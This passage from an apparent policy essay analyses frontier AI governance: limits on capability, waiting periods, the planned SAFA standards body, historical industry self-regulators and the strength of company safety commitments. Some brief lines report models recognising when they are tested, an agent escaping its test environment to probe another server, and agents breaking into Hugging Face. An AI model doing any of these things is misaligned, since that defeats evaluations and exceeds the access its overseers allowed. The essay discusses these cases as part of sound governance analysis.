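A third approach limits models by what they can do. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, wants checkpoints that test whether a model completes tasks, stays within its permissions and behaves safely in an isolated environment. He writes that perplexity cannot show "what an agent will do when handed an API key" (a credential that lets software use an outside service). thezvi reports that Anthropic also prefers capability tests, but criticises the company for not naming a concrete measure of its own.

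These tests are the closest to the harm a limit is supposed to prevent. They also do not necessarily stop the developer with the best model overall. If Birch specialises in code, its model might be the first to fail a test of hacking skill, and Birch would have to stop while Alder continued with a more capable general model. That seems fair if hacking is the danger, though Birch might object that Alder wrote the test.

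Test results are easier to dispute than a count of calculations, and a developer close to the limit has an incentive to test less thoroughly. Pachocki adds that models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. He also warns that the next abilities may be ones nobody tests for today. This is the best argument for a general measure like log-perplexity, which can signal a risk even when nobody knows which ability is behind it.

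OpenAI's phrase "and other measurements" would allow developers to combine measurements. They could check a computing cap before training, log-perplexity during it and dangerous abilities afterwards. Gaming all three would be harder than gaming one. But a small company would have to pay for three kinds of measurement, and every developer would have to stop at whichever limit it reached first.

### Waiting instead of stopping

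Anthropic has not adopted log-perplexity. On November 25, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "we may want limits" on AI systems that build their own successors, but he did not say where to set them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Five days later, he proposed a rule measured in days. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models, and a regulator could extend the wait, InfoQ reports.

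Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei argues that even two weeks would break the tightest loop, in which a model begins improving its successor as soon as its own training ends. OpenAI responded to his essay within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026), but there is also no agreed unit for measuring that difference.

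Days are much easier to count than tokens, and a waiting period has no milestone that only one company might be able to meet. Someone would still have to decide which models are capable enough to trigger the wait, so part of the measurement problem remains. The wait would also mainly affect the leading developers. Sixty days is longer than the roughly seven weeks that a model typically spends at the top of Epoch AI's index, so a developer could lose first place before it was allowed to use its best model for this research. Birch's new model doesn't advance the frontier, so Birch could use it to work on the next one immediately.

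## Who writes and governs the shared standards

A common limit on AI development needs someone to run it, and nobody does yet. The closest candidate is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. It does not appear to have opened by early December 2026. In September, The Information reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI had confirmed on September 15 only that the three companies were developing the idea.

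### How the government dropped out of the plan

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief executive at the time, published the essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. In it, he proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulator.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as "Frontier-class." Developers would submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for hacking skill, help with biological weapons, and signs of deception or attempts to get around safety controls. At first, developers would take part voluntarily and help design the tests. Later, the body would write its own tests and keep them secret so that nobody could train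 a model to pass them. Once the process had proved effective, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger grew serious enough.

Competitors praised the plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "thoughtful," and the heads of Microsoft and its AI division endorsed it, according to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent," according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for something stronger, an agency like the one that regulates American aviation. Still, Hassabis was optimistic and told Axios he wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*,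 2026).

For a few weeks the government seemed interested. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, would have supervised the AI body too. But the draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). 李's Chinese-language report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

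The White House told the three companies to find industry consensus before the government got involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. Zuckerberg and Huang both opposed new oversight, so that condition nearly gave them a veto. The companies decided to go ahead on their own, although some of their representatives still hope for a relationship with the government later. The companies had been discussing a joint body before Amodei publicly called for slower development on September 12, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, so the plan was not just a hurried response to that month's alarm.

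SAFA would therefore start without the two features of the July proposal that would have bound Google most tightly: a supervisor that Google could not ignore and a law requiring Google's models to pass the tests. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August. He is now chair of Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

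### What the new authority would do

The working group has four main tasks in mind for SAFA: supporting outside organisations that test models before release, writing guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, working out what developers' voluntary commitments mean in practice, and setting the qualifications for independent auditors. Members disagree about whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI, the federal testing centre, already tests some models, but some members think it lacks the resources to do so thoroughly. How the two would divide the work is undecided, and Stan noted that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

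Whoever writes a rule has a lot of influence, even over a modest task such as incident reporting. Suppose an AI agent belonging to Alder, the leading developer in the earlier example, escapes from its test environment and looks around another company's server without damaging anything. Alder has to disclose this if developers must report any unauthorised access, but not if they must report only incidents that cause damage. Alder's engineers already know which kinds of incident they have had when they write the definition.

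The people under consideration come from both major American parties and from outside the companies. Asianet Newsable lists Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden, as possible chief executives. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI. According to 李, the working group had not formally approached everyone on the list.

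These leaders are well respected, but their reputations alone would not make SAFA independent. Christiano, for example, recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, so he would be advising on rules for a company to which he has a formal tie. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field with so few experts, but SAFA could manage them by requiring advisers to step aside when their own organisation is discussed.

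It is also unclear who would be covered. Meta and many developers of open-weight models are not expected in the first round of evaluations, although they could come under SAFA's standards if their models reached its thresholds. Zuckerberg's opposition to new oversight seems a more likely reason for Meta's absence than capability alone, since its Muse Spark model came close to the leader in April.

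SAFA would choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model, and Hassabis wants to update the thresholds as capabilities improve. If the thresholds rise with the best models, Birch, the smaller developer, might never reach them, even when its model gains the same hacking skill that SAFA had tested for in Alder's model seven months earlier. A threshold tied to a specific dangerous skill would avoid this problem.

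Being covered could also be good for business. Hassabis expects the "Frontier Lab" label to carry prestige, and a bank choosing an AI supplier might well treat it as a sign of quality. Birch would save the cost of the tests but could not use the label.

Meanwhile, the government has opened a second route to shared rules. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord in September and agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on December 3 the signatories each agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027.

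The accord has the broader membership, since it includes the two companies whose chiefs opposed the original plan. It may also get ahead of SAFA on auditing. If SAFA opens in early 2027, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will have hired their auditors before SAFA can decide who is qualified.

### The Forum and the federal organisation

The leading developers already share an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. To qualify, a company had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to making them safe, and be willing to contribute to joint projects. The founders defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Taken literally, this would admit a company only when its model surpassed every existing one, but the members evidently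 read the definition more loosely.

The Forum mostly produces shared knowledge. It publishes technical reports on subjects such as testing for biological risks, which small developers can read for free, and it helped set up a research fund of more than $10 million, partly with philanthropic money. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This work is useful, but the Forum does not inspect or punish its members. According to 李, SAFA is meant to have more power to enforce its standards. 李 also quotes a person involved in the Forum's work who doubts that another organisation would solve the problem. In that person's experience, companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding something new.

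Google has also proposed an industry-funded Federal AI Regulation Organization in its white paper on AI governance. The organization's main advantage over SAFA is government supervision, and its weak point is self-certification.

The plan is milder than what Hassabis called for in his essay. He wanted an outside body to examine each frontier model before release and eventually to have the power to keep it off the American market. Axios described the essay as a personal manifesto, while the white paper is company policy. Google can therefore benefit from the goodwill the essay earned without having promised to support its strictest proposals.

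### Testing the bodies for fairness

Standards bodies long predate AI, and there are established ways to judge them. Circular A-119, a federal policy, lists what US agencies should look for in a private standards body: openness, a balance of interests, due process, a way to appeal, and consensus. Consensus here means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity, after the group has considered objections. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits many such bodies, also expects them to publish drafts for comment. For a safety standard, it usually considers the drafting committee balanced if no interest group holds more than a third of the seats.

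Neither institution requires independent funding, and many respectable standards bodies rely on industry money. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy make the case for adding this requirement in AI in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They compare developers who fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis.

| Test | SAFA (planned) | Frontier Model Forum | Google's proposed federal organisation |
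|---|---|---|---|
| Open membership | Undecided; Meta and many open-weight developers not expected at first | No; frontier developers only | Depends on its charter |
| Balance of interests | Undecided; Hassabis wanted a mostly independent board | No; all members are developers | Depends on its charter, but the government would supervise |
| Consensus | Undecided | Among members only | Depends on its charter |
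| Appeal | None announced | None known | Depends on its charter |
| Published drafts | None known | Publishes finished reports | Depends on its charter |
| Independent funding | Unlikely; Hassabis expected mostly industry money | No; members pay | No; industry would pay |

The Forum does badly, but it was founded to share research among its members, not to write rules for others. Its closed membership becomes a problem only if SAFA or a legislature adopts its reports as standards. SAFA doesn't have that excuse, because its purpose is to set standards. Its founders still have time to write good rules on appeals and drafts, and such rules would burden them little.

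A board with an independent majority might still be unbalanced. If eight of fifteen members were independent, developers could hold the other seven seats, well above the one-third limit that applies to committees writing safety standards. Independent members may also lack the time or knowledge to challenge the developers' engineers in a technical committee, where much of the drafting would happen.

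Open membership is possible even in a highly technical field. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises the protocols that run the internet, has no formal membership. Mueller and Yoo describe how anyone can join its email discussions and its three yearly meetings. AI testing is harder to open up, because a detailed test for biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon. SAFA could still publish its drafts on incident reporting and auditors' qualifications, and keep only the dangerous test questions secret.

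### What earlier industry bodies achieved

A body could pass all six tests and still be unable to make its largest member comply. Three older organisations give some idea of what enforcement requires.

American chemical companies launched Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's main trade association had to adopt its codes on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. But in the programme's early years, no outsider checked whether members complied, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

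In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, including both members and non-members of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program. To measure how fast each company improved relative to its peers, they took the emissions that plants must report to the government, weighted them by toxicity, and compared them with the level expected for each plant's size and line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

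Companies with the biggest image problems had the most reason to join and may have been slow to improve anyway, so joining didn't necessarily make them worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this selection bias in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) and still found that the programme raised members' pollution. In a companion study, though, they found that it made industrial accidents less likely. This may be because an explosion destroys the owner's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, AI developers may follow shared rules on protecting their model weights from theft more faithfully than rules that mainly protect outsiders.

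The nuclear industry was stricter. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Roughly every two years, a team that includes engineers from other utilities spends a couple of weeks inspecting each plant and grades it. The institute announces the grades at a meeting of the utilities' chief executives, so those with badly run plants are exposed to their peers. The grades also affect what a plant pays for insurance. Emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s. The institute probably deserves some credit, but the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also tightening its rules at the time.

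*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how the institute pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of the company's management, and its top executives soon left. The institute had known about the problem well before the shutdown, but the owner gave way only after the regulator acted.

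FINRA has the clearest legal powers of the three. Nearly all American brokerages that deal with the public must belong to it, so a firm it expels loses most of its business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Members of the public outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that even public members' priorities can shift as their own interests change.

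The SEC's supervision has mattered most when the industry's own regulator failed. In 1994, the economists Christie and Schultz noticed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, was supposed to police those dealers. After an investigation, the SEC censured the NASD in 1996 and got it to commit $100 million over five years to better enforcement. SAFA would have no supervisor to step in like this if it failed to enforce its own standards.

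Even so, critics say that FINRA is soft on large firms. Kahn reports that whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at companies such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, said that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply fully. SLCG, a consulting firm, found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved FINRA's new "restricted" label, but FINRA applied the label to none in the first year. That suggests general leniency more than favouritism towards the biggest firms. SLCG also advises on lawsuits in the securities industry, so it may have its own reasons to be critical.

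Bennett's point applies even more strongly to AI. Alder earns $10 billion a year, or about $1.15 billion every six weeks. If skipping a six-week test earned it just a tenth of that, any fine below about $115 million would leave it better off. Anthropic's proposal to scale legal fines to worldwide revenue would help, but a private body can impose such a fine only on a company that has agreed to pay it.

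### Whether the AI bodies could discipline a leader

Government regulators oversaw all three organisations' industries, but only the nuclear institute and FINRA could penalise members for misbehaviour. The nuclear institute could raise a plant's insurance bill and embarrass its chief executive, and the industry's regulator could close the plant. FINRA could put a firm out of business. In its early years, Responsible Care could do little more than complain, and its members had little reason to listen.

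SAFA has no announced power of either kind. As a private club, it could publish a member's failure or expel the member. Expulsion might hurt Birch if customers relied on the label, but Alder could probably keep its customers by having the best model. SAFA's judgments would matter more if insurers, cloud companies or government buyers required its approval, but cloud companies are an awkward choice because Google owns one of the largest.

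The small number of founders is another weakness. FINRA has roughly 3,000 member firms, so it can usually survive angering any one of them. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each paid a third of SAFA's budget and one left after being disciplined, SAFA could have to cut a third of its staff. It would also lose one of the three founders whose participation makes the standard look shared. Even an unspoken threat to leave might be enough to soften a judgment.

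Competition makes inspection harder too. Most nuclear utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so engineers could study another company's plant without threatening its sales. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn very valuable trade secrets. SAFA would need inspectors who don't work for competitors, which makes the shortage of experts worse. Competition law may also restrict what the companies tell one another.

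The AI companies share some of the fear that held the nuclear industry together. Utilities understood that another accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, and 李 says the incident added to the urgency behind SAFA. But a customer who stops trusting OpenAI can switch to Anthropic the same day, so an accident at one developer may also help its competitors. That makes the shared fear weaker than it was among utilities.

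Google's federal organisation would meet more of the conditions, because a government agency would oversee it. How much that helps depends on the agency's powers. An agency that can only read reports is much weaker than the SEC, which can reject a rule or overturn a penalty. Self-certification would also leave the organisation with less evidence of its own than a nuclear inspection team collects.

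### Why let the industry try anyway

Speed is the best argument for an industry body. Hassabis wants to update the tests about every quarter at first, which a legislature could hardly manage. David Robinson, who recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, says in Emirates 24/7's *AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to police itself* that the time between model generations is "measured in weeks."

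So far, however, the industry body has not been quick. Hassabis hoped to have one running before the end of 2026, but the companies now think it may take until early 2027. California's law was in force before he published his essay. The comparison is a little unfair, because that law lets each developer choose its own thresholds and SAFA would attempt the harder job of agreeing on common rules. But an industry body can update rules quickly only if its members agree, and they have strong reasons to disagree about any rule that would delay one of them more than the others.

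The argument from expertise is more convincing. Even Nguyen and colleagues, who favour strong independence, want developers to contribute technical staff at first, while schools and public institutions train evaluators who can spend their careers outside the companies. But knowing how to measure a model's hacking skill doesn't give anyone special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. A fair body could let engineers lead on the measurements and give other people the larger say in where to set the limit.

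Supporters can also point out that the federal government is offering little else. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes licensing, preferred the FINRA model to direct government regulation. Kahn has doubts about the model but concludes that it may be the closest thing to regulation available under the current administration. Setting up a weak body by next year might prevent more harm than waiting for a stronger agency that Congress may never create.

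Robinson calls self-policing "no substitute for hard law" and says it leaves the companies a lot of freedom. Critics also worry that SAFA could make a law less likely by giving politicians a reason to wait. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who directs the nonprofit LawZero, understands the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wants a precise plan for making them mandatory, along with independent audits. Hassabis writes in his essay that mandatory testing "could quickly follow" once the tests work, but he gives no date and doesn't say who would decide whether they work.

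Some people in the industry fear that SAFA would become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open-weight models, which is close to the "cartel" charge from Cohere's chief executive. Hassabis can answer that his plan exempts smaller developers and gives open-source representatives a place on the board. The exemption spares Birch the cost of the tests but gives it no vote on rules it will have to follow if its models improve. SAFA could give exempt developers voting rights from the start. The founders would give up some control but spend almost no money.

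Foreign governments and companies may be even harder to persuade. Foreign developers would have to pass the American tests if doing so became a condition for selling in the United States. Kahn compares this to drug safety, where many countries rely on American decisions in practice. But Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to resist treating an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards, and they suggest reserving seats for those governments. Srikanth Velamakanni, who chairs the Indian technology association Nasscom, wants India to build on its own commitments and adopt binding rules on transparency and incident reporting.

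Nguyen and colleagues also offer the most complete answer to the funding problem. In their proposal, only money from outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, developers would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions with relevant expertise would carry out the evaluations. Developers would also sign multi-year agreements tying their funding to access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that no company could quietly withdraw its money or the access.

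The plan would remove much of the leverage Alder gets from paying a third of SAFA's budget. Alder could not cut the salaries of the people writing a rule it disliked, and it could not refuse an evaluator access halfway through an agreement without openly breaking that agreement. The plan's main weakness is that it needs outside money. Kahn thinks the White House liked the idea of an industry-funded body partly because taxpayers would not have to pay for it, and a foundation that stepped in might have its own ties to the companies. Any such body would also need expensive security, because its early access to models from every leading developer would make it a prime target for foreign spies. Writing the standards takes far less computing power than testing the models, so the outside money could fund the writing first.

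## Whether leading developers are bound by their own commitments

SAFA has not opened, and state laws cover only part of what the leading developers have promised. Most of the limits on these companies are therefore still ones they wrote for themselves. Five questions help to show how firmly such a promise binds the company that made it:

1. Does it name a definite act, such as publishing a report by a certain date?
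2. Can outsiders see when the duty applies?
3. Who decides whether it applies?
4. Can the company change the promise alone?
5. What happens if the company breaks it?

A bad answer to one of the five questions can leave a commitment weak even if the other four answers are good. Suppose Alder, the leading developer in the earlier example, promises to delay any model that scores above 50 on a hacking test run by outsiders, and to pay its customers damages if it breaks that promise. The promised act is definite and everyone can see the score. But if Alder may raise the limit to 60 the night before a release, the promise does little to constrain it.

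The table below applies the questions to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025 version), and the White House accord of September 2026.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite act? | Yes for reports and reviews; delay only in certain situations | Yes; safeguards before release at "High" and during development at "Critical" | Partly; recommended safeguards for each capability level | Yes for hiring an auditor; vague on what the controls must achieve |
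| Visible trigger? | Yes for report dates; hardly at all for automated research | Partly, through published test results | Partly, through published test results | Yes for the dates agreed in December |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and a safety officer, sometimes also the board | Company leadership; the board can overrule it | Google's own review bodies | Each company |
| Can it amend alone? | Yes, with its board's approval | Yes | Yes | Not the shared text, but it can stop complying |
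| Consequence of a breach? | Internal investigation; no set penalty | No set penalty | No set penalty | Not legally enforceable |

State law can add penalties for some of these promises, but the companies' own documents add none.

### What Anthropic still requires of itself

Until February 2026, Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that pledge and separated the safeguards Anthropic plans to implement regardless of other companies from those it thinks the whole industry needs to adopt. Anthropic writes of the second group that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the old policy presented some of these industry-wide recommendations as unilateral commitments.

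The two lists differ most for the more dangerous models, such as one that could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect such a model well enough that even this team would be unlikely to get around the safeguards reliably or cause a catastrophe with a stolen model. This would probably require security close to SL4, a level that the research organisation RAND designed to stop most attacks by the world's best hackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, identify the most likely routes to an attack and share its recommendations with policymakers. For known weapons, it expects to meet its industry recommendation at all times but does not guarantee this.

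Anthropic's main reason for the change is that one company cannot control the total risk. If it paused development to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and Anthropic would be less able to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also thinks the strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Thezvi notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments. Karnofsky wants people to judge each change on its merits. He thinks it should be hard to change a good policy for bad reasons, but that not every change should be hard. He would have argued for a far less ambitious first version if he had thought every later change would count against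 the company.

That approach suits a plan better than a commitment, which people rely on because they expect the company to keep it even when it would rather not. One critic replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had repeatedly called the policy an explicit commitment and encouraged outsiders to hold the company to it.

The policy's remaining firm commitments are mostly about disclosure. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it finds that using an unreleased model internally could pose significantly greater risks than the models it has already assessed, it must analyse that model within 30 days. At least 200 employees must receive each report unredacted. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Outsiders can easily notice a missing report, so these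 duties do well on the first two questions.

Anthropic's chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead with a model. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the danger hard to avoid anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors. This extra check is useful because that is the argument a company in a race is most tempted to make.

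Anthropic can also amend the policy without any outsider's consent, as long as it publishes the new version and lists the changes. It did so four times between February and July 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter, such as one in April that gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Others loosened it. Before July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to read unredacted reports, but the July version only requires that at least 200 people be given access.

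The same July version changed when Anthropic would count AI research as automated. One way to cross this threshold is for AI to help double the pace of progress. Anthropic clarified that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Its argument is reasonable, because a steady pace may continue. But crossing the threshold also triggers the duties to delay a model and to have outsiders review a heavily redacted report. Anthropic defined the threshold, may revise it and decides whether its own models cross it.

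The threshold could realistically be met. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Anthropic itself judges whether that amounts to double the earlier pace.

### Promises that depend on a competitor

Anthropic kept a duty to delay in some situations, but that duty depends on what competitors do. A simple game-theory model shows why a conditional commitment like this can either make cooperation safe or give a company that cheats an excuse.

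Suppose Alder and its smaller rival, Birch, each have a model that needs three more months of safety work. Each can wait or release now. Higher numbers mean a better result for that company:

| | Birch waits | Birch releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder waits** | Alder 3, Birch 3 | Alder 0, Birch 4 |
| **Alder releases** | Alder 4, Birch 0 | Alder 1, Birch 1 |

Without an agreement, Alder does better by releasing whatever Birch does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if Birch waits, and 1 instead of 0 if Birch releases. Birch faces the same choice, so both release and get 1, although each would get 3 if both waited.

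Now each company promises to wait as long as the other does, and an independent inspector watches them both. If Alder secretly prepares a release, the inspector notices with probability q, and Birch then releases too. Alder can expect

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4 = 4 − 3q

from cheating, compared with 3 from waiting. Waiting is better if q is more than one third, so even a mediocre inspector can keep the agreement going.

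Inspectors can also raise false alarms. If a mistaken report leads both companies to release with probability f, waiting is worth only 3 − 2f. The inspector must then catch cheating with a probability above (1 + 2f)/3, which is about 53% when f is 30%.

If Alder itself judges whether Birch is waiting, however, it can announce that it lacks strong evidence of Birch's compliance, release its model and collect 4 without violating the wording of its promise. Birch can anticipate this, so it has little reason to wait.

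These numbers describe a case in which Alder gains by being the only one to release. If Alder is so worried about its own model that releasing alone is worth only 2, it has no reason to cheat while Birch waits, and only needs to know that Birch is waiting. Developers that say they would slow down if others did are claiming to be in this position, and if they mean it, they would lose little by accepting an outside inspector.

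Anthropic's policy requires it to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that case. It must then match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and delay until it can.

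Neither of the two cases covers a close race with one careless competitor, which is also when a developer would lose the most by delaying. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing even where neither case applies, but this commits it only to considering a pause.

The burden of proof widens the gap, because neither duty applies when Anthropic doesn't know enough about its competitors. Suppose it has five relevant competitors, each with an independent 90% chance of convincingly proving that it is safe. All five would succeed only 59% of the time. The other case, in which Anthropic is in the lead, may be just as rare, since leads seldom last long.

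OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguard requirements only if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the competitor, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

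If OpenAI is unsure what a competitor has done, it must keep its safeguards, whereas the same uncertainty releases Anthropic from its duty to delay. OpenAI's clause is therefore better as written. But OpenAI itself confirms the competitor's behaviour and assesses the resulting risk, and it could easily keep its safeguards slightly stronger than those of a very careless competitor. If two companies had the same clause and each responded to the other's latest cut, their safeguards could keep weakening, although the condition on overall risk is meant to prevent this.

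Google DeepMind's commitments depend more broadly on what other organisations do. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not specify which organisations, how many of them or what evidence it would need, so a company could honestly cite that sentence to justify almost any decision.

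All three companies make the fair point that a safeguard against theft does less good if thieves can steal an equally capable model from another developer. But they are also one another's main competitors, so if each waits for the others to adopt a safeguard, none has to adopt it. A smaller developer can do little about this, because adopting the safeguard on its own won't satisfy a condition that covers the whole field.

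### One step alone and two with others

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) separates what Anthropic would do alone from what it would do only with others. In the first step, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with continuing, employee-like access who check whether it follows its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though Amodei thinks some of this is legally difficult without government support. In the third, governments would coordinate with authoritarian countries, including on how to verify compliance.

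It makes sense that only the first step is unconditional. Anthropic gives up some time and secrecy to evaluators, but they don't hold its models back while competitors carry on. They could also serve as the inspector in the game, which would make the second step easier. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei making a similar argument, that he expects voluntary standard-setting to go better with evaluators permanently in place. But this only works if competitors have evaluators too, because Anthropic's evaluators can't tell it anything about Google.

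OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would adopt the same measure, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. If AI is speeding up its own development, as Amodei fears, keeping the best models from the public would not slow that process, because a company's own researchers could still use them.

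Even the unconditional step is hard to define. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that the developers are letting evaluators in without giving them an employee's full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. The companies have a real reason for caution, but they also decide what "employee-like" means.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and asks for a law that would require them and also cover risk assessments, audits, speed limits on self-improving AI, and the overall pace of development. Asking for a law is some evidence of good faith, because Anthropic could not amend it alone. In the same essay, he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This is his most sweeping promise and one of the least binding, since it depends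 entirely on what the company believes. thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice in time if he is wrong.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition can make the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that when Amodei called for a slower race, Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Karpf's objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a sincere leader can still misjudge when to stop, and outsiders would have no way to overrule him.

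### The White House accord

The promises in the one-page accord of September 29 don't depend on what competitors do. The signatories committed to its measures "regardless of whether this is required of companies," according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company would run internal controls on its models, have a team check that those controls work, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all.

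Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, describes how Meta's chief executive proposed the accord at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted it. The accord makes every company responsible for its own technology, which fits Zuckerberg's opposition to government review. Its committee of independent directors also resembles Meta's own arrangement, so Meta had relatively little to change.

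Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign the accord. Its coverage is odd because both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, while Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed.

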